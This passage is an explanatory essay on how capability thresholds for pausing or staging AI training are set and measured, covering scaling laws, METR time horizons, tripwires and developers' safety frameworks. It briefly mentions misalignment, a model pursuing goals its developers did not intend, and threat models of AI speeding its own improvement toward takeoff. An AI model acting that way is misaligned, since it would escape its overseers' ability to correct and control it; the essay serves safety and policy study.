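# Capability thresholds for pausing or staging AI training runs, and why gradual progress makes the stopping point hard to identify

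## How capability rises in training, and why no stopping point stands out

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which an AI developer must add safeguards, halt training, or hold back release. A typical example is the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. Most proposals to pause AI training or carry it out in stages need such a threshold, but choosing the stopping point is hard because a model gains ability in small steps during training, with no moment at which it visibly changes from safe to dangerous.

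### What happens in a training run

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The first stage of training, pretraining, sets these numbers by having the model predict text. The text is cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2.4, in natural logarithms, means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about one in eleven. The program shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, then repeats this step with the next batch of text. In the standard runs in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan,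 McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), each of these steps processed about half a million tokens, and a run had 250,000 steps.

The loss falls in a remarkably regular way as developers spend more computation ("compute") on training. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the usual form of the relation, a power law:

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here C is the compute, L∞ is the floor on the loss, A is a constant, and α sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. Kaplan and colleagues, who fitted the law without a floor, found a small exponent, about 0.05 when compute is allocated optimally. At that value, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 per cent, and doubling the compute cuts it by about 3 per cent. Their relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes the same predictable decline across many language and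 vision tasks. The slope can differ between settings, which is why *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the law as a local empirical model and not as a theorem.

In practice, developers do not train a model until it has learned all it is going to learn. Kaplan and colleagues found that developers get the lowest loss from a fixed compute budget by training a very large model and stopping well before the loss levels off. So a run usually ends at a point set by the budget or the schedule, while the loss is still falling.

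Reinforcement learning follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and the training program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Programming and mathematics suit this method because a computer can verify the answers, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. The method is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Ability can therefore rise quickly in one field and slowly in another, and a single overall score hides the difference.

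Throughout both stages, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints. The developer can test, use or sell a checkpoint just like a finished model. A training run therefore produces a long series of models, each trained a little further than the one before, and deciding when to stop means deciding which checkpoint should be the last.

### Lines to draw and things to halt

The easiest line to draw is a compute threshold, a limit on the number of arithmetical operations used for training, because anyone can calculate that number beforehand. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 1.5 billion parameters needs about 1.2 × 10²¹ operations at their standard settings. But this number doesn't determine how capable the model will be, since better methods get more capability from the same amount of compute. Effective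 compute is an attempt to correct for this by counting a more efficient run as a larger one.

A capability threshold needs a measure of ability itself. The one that appears most often in arguments about pace is the time horizon, from METR, a nonprofit organisation that tests AI models. It is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually half. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced it on the finding that the time a human expert needs for a task is a strong predictor of whether a model will succeed at it. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks against the clock (for some tasks it has only an estimate of the time), has the model attempt each task several times, and fits a curve:

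p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon, the value of t at which p is one half. The horizon measures the difficulty of the work, not how long the model can run by itself. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

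Capability gain is continuous if it comes in steps that are small compared with the whole rise, whether fast or slow, and lumpy if it comes in a few large jumps, each hard to predict from the steps before it. Both definitions depend heavily on how capability is measured. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, so whether a new model is a big leap or a small increment depends partly on the test used. For example, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

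A pause is a halt that ends after a stated time or when a condition is met, and it can apply to training, internal use or release. Halting training stops the newest checkpoint from improving, but every saved copy stays available. Holding back release keeps a model from the public while the developer's staff continue to use it, and that use is now substantial. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's coding agents, which write and run programs on their own, completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks of two to four hours in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that AI companies hold unreleased models more powerful than the public ones. A rule that covers only release would let developers keep using those models, and if they use them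 to build the next one, the rule would do little to slow the rise in ability.

### Each step looks like the last

The difficulty of choosing a stopping point has four parts, and the plainest is that neighbouring checkpoints hardly differ. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted a formula for the loss during a run, in which N is the number of parameters and S the number of steps taken with large batches of text:

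L(N, S) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 + (2,100 / S)^0.76

For a model of one billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of about 2.43 after 100,000 steps. Another 10,000 steps lower it by about 0.004, or 0.15 per cent. Anyone who judged the earlier checkpoint acceptable would struggle to say what is wrong with the later one, and the same would be true after another 10,000 steps.

Checkpoints of current models may be almost as close together in capability. In November 2026 METR published a graph of a capability index for Anthropic's models, some of them unreleased. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and took each pair to be two checkpoints of one pretrained model. The models in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points, or about three weeks of progress at the graph's trend of 29 points a year. The pairing is one reader's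 inference from a chart, but gaps of this size are plausible.

An ability may improve abruptly even while the loss falls smoothly, because the loss averages over everything the model predicts and a dangerous skill may be a tiny part of that. A sudden jump would not make the stopping point easier to choose if nobody could foresee it, since the checkpoint just before the jump would look as harmless as the earlier ones.

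### Test error spans many steps

Small steps in capability are a problem for developers because their tests are too coarse to place each checkpoint on the scale. A little algebra shows how large the problem is.

Suppose that an ability doubles every D months and stands at h₀ today. After t months it stands at h₀ · 2^(t/D), so it reaches a threshold T at

t* = D · log₂(T/h₀)

A test does not deliver h₀. It delivers an interval from L to U in which h₀ probably lies. If the truth is at the top of the interval, the crossing comes after D · log₂(T/U) months, and if it is at the bottom, after D · log₂(T/L) months. Subtract one from the other and T cancels:

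uncertainty in the crossing date = D · log₂(U/L)

The logarithm counts the doublings that fit inside the interval, and each doubling takes D months. Because T has dropped out of the formula, a developer who moves the threshold changes the expected date of reaching it but not the uncertainty in that date.

METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026 and gave an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is about 6.5 times the lower, a gap of 2.7 doublings. Newsroom America puts the recent pace at about one doubling every four months, so the gap equals about 11 months of progress. If the threshold were 167 hours, METR's figure for a month of human work, models on this trend would cross it somewhere between 6 and 17 months after the measurement.

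Other models also have wide intervals. METR (2026), a January note on the measure's limitations by one of its main designers, gives an even wider interval for Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, and puts the historical error at a factor of about two in each direction. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the interval for Opus 4.5's successor, Opus 4.6. At a doubling time of four months, these ranges correspond to the following lengths of time.

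| Measurement | 95% interval | Doublings inside it | Uncertainty in crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical error, a factor of 2 each way | ratio of 4 | 2.0 | 8 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5, earlier task suite | 1 h 49 min to 20 h 25 min | 3.5 | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.3 to 66 hours | 3.6 | 15 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8.5 to 55 hours | 2.7 | 11 months |

Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. At that rate, an uncertainty of 11 months covers about four successive models, any of which could be the first to cross the threshold. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a single evaluation. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it rises by about 8 per cent in two weeks, which is far too little for the test to detect.

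The calculation assumes, among other things, that the doubling time is known and constant. Four months is a recent pace. METR's January note reports a roughly sixfold rise in horizons over the preceding nine months, but puts the long-run trend at one doubling every six to seven months. At that slower rate, the 11 months would become 16 to 19. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every variation. This supports the estimate of the past trend but doesn't show that the trend will continue. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models are now improving on clearly defined tests at roughly twice their earlier speed, though Anthropic redacted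 the most important evidence. If the doubling time fell to two months, the uncertainty would shrink to a little over 5 months, but the same 2.7 doublings would still fit inside it, and the developer would have half the time to react. Fithian's result is another reason to doubt a constant rate, since equal multiples of the horizon need not be equally hard to achieve.

The interval also depends on assumptions. METR computes it by repeatedly drawing random samples of its tasks and refitting the curve to each, so it mainly reflects which tasks happen to be in the suite. In a March post on its modelling choices, METR (2026) names this as the largest source of error and finds that other reasonable curves mostly give lower horizons for recent models but stay inside the interval. However, the suite has no task longer than 30 hours, and METR calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable, so there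 is little evidence for the interval's upper end of 55 hours. Newer and longer tasks may help, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) call these capabilities "harder to measure" later in the title of METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

The errors are also probably correlated, because every model faces the same tasks and a suite that overstates one model's ability will probably overstate the next one's. METR makes a weaker version of this point in its January note, where it says that model performance is correlated and that the error bars for comparisons between models are therefore "a bit smaller". But it adds that there is little sense in asking whether a model is 10 or 20 per cent above the previous best. In a reanalysis, ErnestScribbler similarly found that a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor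 of 2.3 in either direction while barely changing the doubling time.

Testing more models will not average out an error they all share, so a developer will remain uncertain about the date when capability crosses the threshold. A factor of 2.3 alone shifts that date by almost five months in either direction. Shared error would have somewhat less effect on a limit on how far each model may go beyond the last one than on a limit at an absolute level.

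### The danger does not lie in the model alone

Even perfect tests would measure only the model, and harm also depends on the conditions around it. A model that is skilled at finding software flaws does limited damage while its safeguards hold and only vetted users can access it. It does much more if someone steals a copy and removes the safeguards, but less if the software's maintainers have had three months to fix the flaws with the same model's help. These conditions can all change in a week without any further training.

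The danger also depends on how reliable a misuser needs the model to be. Someone who can try an attack a hundred times, and loses nothing by failing, can work with a low success rate, but a plan that fails at the first mistake needs a high one. The required success rate makes a large difference to where the line falls. METR's March figures for Opus 4.6 imply a horizon of about 12 hours at a 50% success rate and about 70 minutes at 80%, a gap of more than three doublings. If both horizons double every four months, models reach a given task length at 80% about 13 months after they reach it at 50%. Horizons also vary by field. In METR's comparison, they are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

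A capability threshold is a developer's advance guess about the world the model will enter, expressed as a property of the model. The guess can be good, but even if people set the threshold and measure the model well, they may still stop training in the wrong place.

### One more step can always be defended

Developers also have incentives not to stop. A developer that stops immediately has idle hardware, loses sales and falls behind competitors. Developers also value using their models internally. OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 30 per cent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 per cent of its headcount. Stopping lowers the chance of a harm that may have been several steps away, but if nothing goes wrong, the developer will never learn whether it needed to stop.

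Suppose the dangerous level is equally likely to lie at any of the next thirty steps, and no test can show when the model has passed it. The next step then has about a 3 per cent chance of crossing that level and an almost certain benefit, so many reasonable people would continue. The same reasoning applies to each later step, but after ten steps the chance of having crossed is one in three, even though no single step looked very risky. Even a cautious developer can reasonably defend waiting by arguing that a pause does the most good when it comes as late as is safe. A developer acting in good faith can therefore take on a large total risk by judging each step by itself, which small steps encourage.

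People have proposed four ways to deal with the lack of a clear stopping point. A developer can set a capability threshold in advance, test for it, and commit to act when a model reaches it. It can stop well below the dangerous level, so that even a large error in the tests leaves a safety margin. It can release the model in small steps, starting with weaker versions, fewer users or fewer functions, and learn from each step before taking the next. Or it can limit how fast capability rises so that safety work keeps up, without naming a stopping point.

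## Setting the line in advance and testing for it

Pausing AI development as late as is safe requires knowing where the danger begins, because a pause that comes even slightly too late is useless. *Pause For Thought*, blogger Scott Alexander's account in Astral Codex Ten of a debate among forecasters and AI-risk activists, calls this plan the surgical pause. The main benefit of a pause is time for alignment research, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. This research goes better with more advanced models to experiment on, so six months just before dangerous AI arrives are more useful than six months now. The length of the pause depends on how far ahead the leader is. If one country is about to build dangerous AI and its rival is two years behind, Alexander puts the right pause at 1.9999 years, which uses almost the whole lead without losing it. In theory the leading company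 could pause alone, though coordination would allow more time.

Alexander admits that we might not know when we are on the verge of dangerous AI, or how large the lead is. Supporters of the plan reply that developers should be very conservative about both. In the Claude Mythos Preview example, models would cross the one-month threshold between 6 and 17 months after the measurement. But a cautious developer that stops at the early end of this range rather than the middle gives up five or six months of progress, so its researchers spend the pause studying weaker models. The surgical pause therefore needs a rule, agreed beforehand, for what evidence would show that dangerous AI is close.

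### Tripwires and limit evals

Such rules are usually if-then commitments. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) describes the general form as a commitment that if a model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and will delay release or development if necessary. He calls X a tripwire. Such a commitment disrupts development less than an immediate pause, because work continues until a model reaches the tripwire. It also gives the developer time to prepare safeguards that take years to build, such as protection against model theft by a well-funded attacker.

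Karnofsky would reserve tripwires for threats with a nontrivial chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. The safeguards should also be hard to put in place, since a developer can adopt an easy one as soon as the risk seems plausible. He leaves out dangers that society could contain in time. If AI made fraud easier, for example, banks might respond to early cases by improving their defences before the losses became very large. His six candidates include the ability to advise a non-expert on making and releasing a biological weapon, and the ability to automate AI research itself.

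A tripwire is of little use without a test, so Karnofsky pairs each one with a limit eval, the hardest test of the ability that anyone could run in practice within a year or so. For biological weapons, the model might have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task of the same difficulty. Because limit evals are slow and expensive, developers would mostly run cheaper tests. A good cheaper test is one that any model able to pass the limit eval would also pass, so a model that fails it is very probably below the tripwire. A model that passes the limit eval might still be harmless in the real world, but no harder test remains. Karnofsky thinks the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability, and act accordingly.

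One developer's commitment doesn't stop its competitors. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett propose that a developer whose model fails a set of dangerous-capability tests should stop training that model, stop developing and deploying similar ones, and publish no related research. Other developers would be notified and do the same. They would all resume only after investigating the capability and meeting agreed safety thresholds. The scheme could rest on public pressure, an agreement among developers, contracts with a shared auditor, or law. Alaga and Schuett count antitrust law among the main obstacles, because competitors who agree to stop together may violate it.

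They also call the danger threshold one of the most important and most difficult parts of the scheme. It has to be high, because pausing is so intrusive, but low enough to catch every dangerous model, and they don't propose a value. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93 per cent agreed that companies should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". That agreement does little to settle where the threshold should be, because the disagreement is over what "sufficiently" means.

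Developers can at least make a pause less disruptive by planning for it. Alaga and Schuett relay the advice that a developer should plan which other projects would use the idle hardware and avoid promising release dates. A developer that has done both has less reason to argue for training a little further when the test result comes in.

### Why a plan made beforehand can be rational

Philosophers have studied the same problem in a simpler setting. *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (Quinn, 1990) describes a man attached to a device whose dial runs from 0, where he feels no pain, to 1,000, where he is in agony. Each week he may turn the dial up by one and receive $10,000, but he can never permanently turn it back. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so at each one he prefers to turn the dial up and take the money. If he always acts on this preference, he ends up in agony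 that he would not have accepted for any amount of money.

Quinn argues that the man should choose an acceptable stopping point and stick to it. This conflicts with a standard theory of rational choice, which says that nobody should forgo what he prefers all things considered, because the man still prefers one more step when he reaches his chosen setting. White (2017) argues for reasoning from a hypothetical plan, describes the general conditions that call for it, and defends it against the charge that it is an ad hoc fix for one odd case.

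In the earlier example of thirty training steps, each with a risk of about 3 per cent, a developer that plans beforehand adds up the risks instead of judging each step by itself. If it will accept a total risk of one in ten, it stops after three steps. The fourth step's small risk is no longer a reason to take it, because the developer already accounted for the size of each risk when it made the plan.

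The self-torturer can try all the settings before he decides, so he knows roughly where the pain becomes unbearable. A developer can't test a model it hasn't trained. It has to plan from a forecast, and should set the line lower to allow for error in that forecast. But the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, at least if nobody has stolen or published the later one. Going a step too far in training is therefore easier to undo than going a step too far in release.

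A line can be worth setting even if its exact position is arbitrary. People often object that there is no reason to stop after three steps rather than four, but this depends on the two being almost alike, and if they are, choosing the wrong one does almost no harm. Having no line could lead to the full harm that the steps add up to. Speed limits are similarly reasonable even though nobody can show that driving at 50 kilometres an hour is safe and at 51 is not.

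This reply works for small errors in placing the line, but not for large ones that come from the developer misjudging the threat. Karnofsky observed in 2024 that companies had published their tripwires without explaining how they chose them. Without that explanation, an outsider can't tell a reasonable guess from a bad one.

### From the threat to the response

A working threshold needs six decisions, which a developer should make before training the model in question. Biological weapons serve as the example here.

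1. **The threat.** The developer describes how the harm would come about, for instance by a novice following a model's instructions to make a known pathogen.
2. **The capability threshold.** It states the ability that the threat requires. OpenAI's version is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to someone with basic relevant training, compared with the tools available in 2021.
3. **The proxy test.** Nobody can safely test whether a novice could make a weapon, so the developer tests something related, such as whether the model can find the fault in a failed laboratory procedure.
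4. **The warning line.** The developer picks the score at which it will act, and sets it below the level that it thinks corresponds to the threshold. The distance between them is the safety buffer.
5. **The test interval.** It decides how far a model may grow before the next test.
6. **The response.** It commits to what it will do at the warning line: add safeguards, hold back release, or halt training.

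The proxy test is strong evidence only when a model fails it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with European and Californian law, explains that some tests can help to rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't prove that it has. The developer therefore has to decide beforehand how to treat a model that passes but may not have reached the threshold. OpenAI reports that it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. Under that rule, an unclear result leads to more caution, and the developer can't cite it as a reason to carry on.

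The required buffer size depends on the test interval. Suppose a model reaches the warning line at an effective compute of W and the capability threshold at B × W, and the developer tests each time effective compute grows by a factor of k. In the worst case, the model is just short of the warning line at one test and its effective compute has grown to almost k × W by the next. It is then still below the threshold by a factor of about B/k.

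Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, called for a test at every fourfold increase in effective compute and aimed for a sixfold buffer between the warning line and the threshold. If a model tests just under the warning line at effective compute W, the next test comes by 4W, when the model would still need 1.5 times as much effective compute to reach the threshold at 6W. If a run takes 30 days to go from W to 4W at a constant rate, it takes another 20 days to reach 6W, so the developer has up to 20 days to get a result and act on it while training continues.

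However, a model also improves in ways that the compute count can miss, such as through better reinforcement learning, tools and instructions. If such work doubles the effective compute between two tests, the model reaches 4 × 2 = 8 times W, a third beyond the threshold, without a warning from any test. The guarantee holds only if k × g is less than B, where g is the gain that the compute count misses. With Anthropic's numbers, it fails for any g above 1.5.

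The same factor of 1.5 has to cover errors in the test and errors in B, which is the weakest part of the calculation. To know that the threshold lies at six times the warning line, a developer would have to know how the dangerous ability grows with compute beyond the range in which the developer has trained models. If the ability appears suddenly, the estimate could be badly wrong.

### Testing more often

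A developer can recover some of this margin by testing more often. The table keeps the sixfold buffer and changes only the interval.

| Growth in effective compute between tests | Margin left at the next test | Tests needed for hundredfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1.5x | about 3 |
| 2x | 3x | about 7 |
| 1.5x | 4x | about 11 |
| 1.2x | 5x | about 25 |

Moving from a fourfold to a twofold interval doubles the margin, which would cover the twofold gain that broke the guarantee. After that, each extra test adds less margin, and the margin can never exceed the buffer itself. Thorough evaluations also take METR one to two weeks each, so running 25 of them one after another would take between six months and a year. It is more practical to run a quick test at short intervals and save the thorough evaluation for when the quick test gives cause for concern.

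Testing more often helps catch capability growth between tests, but it doesn't fix a bad test, because a proxy that understates what a model can do will probably do so at every checkpoint. Testing at fixed compute intervals can also leave long gaps in which a model improves by other means, which is a reason to test at regular time intervals as well. Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) suggests measuring the pace of software progress every two months, and warns that labs may need to repeat other tests more often as progress speeds up.

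Developers can measure a model's loss at every training step with almost no extra computation. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss (Pachocki, 2026). He also proposed common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* supports the idea and suggests that the first milestone should concern monitorability, meaning how reliably developers can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

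A limit on perplexity would nearly remove the problem of the test interval, but perplexity would be a much worse proxy. OpenAI's log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, but a perplexity limit would have registered almost none of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the two models' scores differ little although the models are almost three years apart, because the gains of those years came mainly from later training and from models that reason at length before answering.

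Mint's *Explained* reports that Pachocki himself lists this weakness, along with the difficulty of comparing companies that use different data. He also expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in intelligence as models approach the lowest loss that the data allow. The safety buffer, measured in perplexity, would then have to shrink to cover the same gain in intelligence. The AI-risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, raises an even more basic objection, that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of perplexity. Without such a prediction, a developer can check exactly whether a model has crossed the line but has little basis for deciding where to draw it. Pachocki has not set a first limit or a date.

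### The rules that developers have adopted

OpenAI first published thresholds in its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, while its models were still far from them, so that it could plan its response. The second version, from April 2025, sets two capability levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it. A model at the Critical level also needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

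For cybersecurity, Critical means that a model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target given only a general goal. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "halt further development" of a model at this level until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This limits training, but it oddly lets development resume once safeguards are specified, which is easier than building ones that work. The general rule that safeguards must sufficiently reduce the risk during development partly closes this gap. In September 2026, OpenAI placed a model, Astra, at the Critical level for the first time.

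OpenAI has since added rules that don't depend on a single level. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal use and external release, and requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. OpenAI also asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and trains its frontier models without live internet access. A review between stages is easy to schedule, because the company always knows when it is about to give its employees a new model. But the review can come too late for a danger that arises within the research stage, so the evidence gathered during training matters.

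Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It derives them by working out the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then identifying the minimum abilities a model would need to cause it. The levels cover misuse, AI research and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compares these rules with those of ten other companies.

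| Developer and level | What the level describes | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A significant increase in existing risks of severe harm | Security controls during development, but no halt |
| OpenAI, Critical | A new kind of threat with no ready precedent | A halt until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, Critical Capability Levels | The minimum ability needed for severe harm | Conditions for halting development |
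| Meta, critical | An ability that uniquely enables a catastrophic scenario | Meta stops development if it can't reduce the risk |
| Amazon, Critical Capability Thresholds | An ability that could cause severe risks to public safety | Safeguards, but no conditions for halting development |

Of the twelve policies, nine have conditions for halting release and eight have conditions for halting development. Naver, Amazon and xAI have conditions only for halting release, and Cohere has neither kind. The count was made before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, and it doesn't measure how strict the conditions are.

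The law now requires some companies to set thresholds but lets them decide where. Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, must define tiers of risk in terms of model capabilities. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. California requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use for catastrophic risk. In its framework for these two sets of rules, OpenAI's stated response to excessive risk is not to deploy the model until further safeguards have reduced the risk.

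Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the written commitments in twelve of these documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that adopted the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, and much of the shortfall therefore has causes other than the novelty of the field. A company may do more or less in practice than it has written down.

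Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it will tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. Most also used phrases like "may consider" for major actions such as pausing development, and left it unclear who makes the final decision. A threshold this vague loses the advantage of planning ahead, because the developer still has to decide whether to stop when one more step looks most attractive.

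A developer can also move the line. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework now that models were approaching or reaching its Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). There are good reasons to do this, since a company knows more about a danger when a model is close to it than it did three years before. But the self-torturer could also say, when he reaches the setting where he planned to stop, that he now understands pain better. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification, and argue that outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is learning or backsliding unless it publishes what it changed and why. A stricter rule would apply new thresholds only to later models, so that no company could loosen a line for the model that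 has just reached it.

### A line for AI that speeds up AI research

Thresholds are hardest to set for AI that helps to build better AI, because they depend on the rate of progress, which takes time to observe. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes in full OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement, which has two alternative conditions. One is a "superhuman research-scientist agent". The other is a generation of model improvement (such as the step from OpenAI's o1 to o3) in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), "sustainably for several months".

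OpenAI can confirm the second condition only after the fact. If "several months" means four, the company would have built about four generations of models before it could be sure, equivalent to 20 months of progress at the 2024 pace. The first condition could trigger a halt sooner, but according to the critique, neither condition is measurable, and OpenAI's definition doesn't include a test for a superhuman research scientist. A shorter waiting period would produce more false alarms, because a single fast result may be luck.

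Forethought, a research organisation, has proposed a lower line with a warning before it. Its threshold is AI that makes a company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. Software progress includes better algorithms, data and training methods, which reduce the computation needed for a given ability. The warning line is reached when the pace doubles, so that the company makes three years' worth of progress in 18 months, plausibly because of AI. Forethought proposes that the company pause at that point unless it has strong protections, including security against theft by a state and an outside body that approves major decisions.

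The long measurement period makes this warning come later than it might seem. Suppose the pace rises in a straight line from its old level to three times that level over 18 months. The average over the period is double the old pace, so the warning comes when the pace has already reached the threshold, leaving no buffer. Forethought also offers a shorter version, one year's progress in six months, for cases where AI is very likely the cause. In the same example, that warning would come after 12 months, when the pace is about 2.3 times the old one, and the company would have six months left before the threshold.

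Forethought recognises that neither version helps much if the acceleration is sudden, so it adds a test of whether a model can do a set of AI research tasks by itself. The test can be fairly crude, as long as it is very implausible that a model could fail it and still triple the pace. It follows the same logic as Karnofsky's cheap tests, and it gives a result before the company puts the model to work.

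The critique of OpenAI's level proposes a halt when METR's 50 per cent time horizon passes two months, as judged by an independent body. Two months is roughly how long a good researcher takes to write a paper for a leading machine-learning conference. This line is much more concrete than "superhuman", and a company could not wait for several months of acceleration before acting on it. But two months of work is about 334 hours, roughly twenty times the longest horizon METR thinks its current tasks can measure reliably. If the horizon doubles every four months from the Mythos Preview measurement, models would cross the line between 10 and 21 months after the spring of 2026. METR would need much longer tasks before then to tell when models had crossed it.

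## Stopping early, by a wide margin

A threshold such as the two-month time horizon is useful only if a test gives warning while there is still time to act. Some researchers expect no such warning and would stop AI development well short of any ability known to be dangerous. Much of their case comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

### Why no alarm will sound

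Yudkowsky's October 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* describes a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley asked students to complete a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care responded only 10 per cent of the time. When three students sat together, five of the eight groups did nothing, even after the smoke made them cough.

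Yudkowsky's explanation is that nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone stays calm and watches the others, who are doing the same. A fire alarm gets people to leave even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. Everyone hears it and knows that the others hear it, so they can leave without embarrassment. He expects plenty of signs of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can, but no equivalent of the fire alarm. Grace (2021) restates the claim as a prediction that no development in AI will make it common knowledge that being alarmed is socially acceptable.

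Part of his evidence is that inventors have failed to foresee their own breakthroughs. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Outsiders know even less. Achievements in AI are also hard to interpret, because the impressive feats that machines manage first tend to be those that were easier than people thought. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, researchers learned more about chess than about general intelligence. A sceptic can say something similar about each new achievement.

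These examples suggest that forecasters can feel equally confident that a technology is decades away whether or not it is. They don't show that AGI is near, and Yudkowsky accepts that people also said "fifty years" when it really was fifty years. In lines that MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reprinted, he concludes that people who wait for certainty will at best act too late to help much.

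Yudkowsky wrote about when to begin safety research, but his argument applies equally to stopping. The social half of it, that voicing alarm is embarrassing, has weakened. Common Dreams reported that by November 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was publicly calling for slower progress and two members of Congress wanted a ban. However, they still disagree about how close the danger is, and Amodei rejects a full pause.

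One reader commented on the essay that people respond to fire alarms because they have practised since childhood. If so, even a fairly arbitrary signal could work, provided people had trained to act on it. Karnofsky's tripwires rest on a similar idea. But such training doesn't help if the signal comes too late.

### Small changes with large effects

A smooth rise in ability could still have a sudden effect, as Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their main example is nuclear fission, in which each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. If each neutron leads on average to 0.99 neutrons in the next generation, the neutron population falls to 1/23,000 of its initial size after a thousand generations, while at 1.01 it grows 21,000-fold.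 Adding a little uranium can move this average from below 1 to above 1 without changing the underlying physics.

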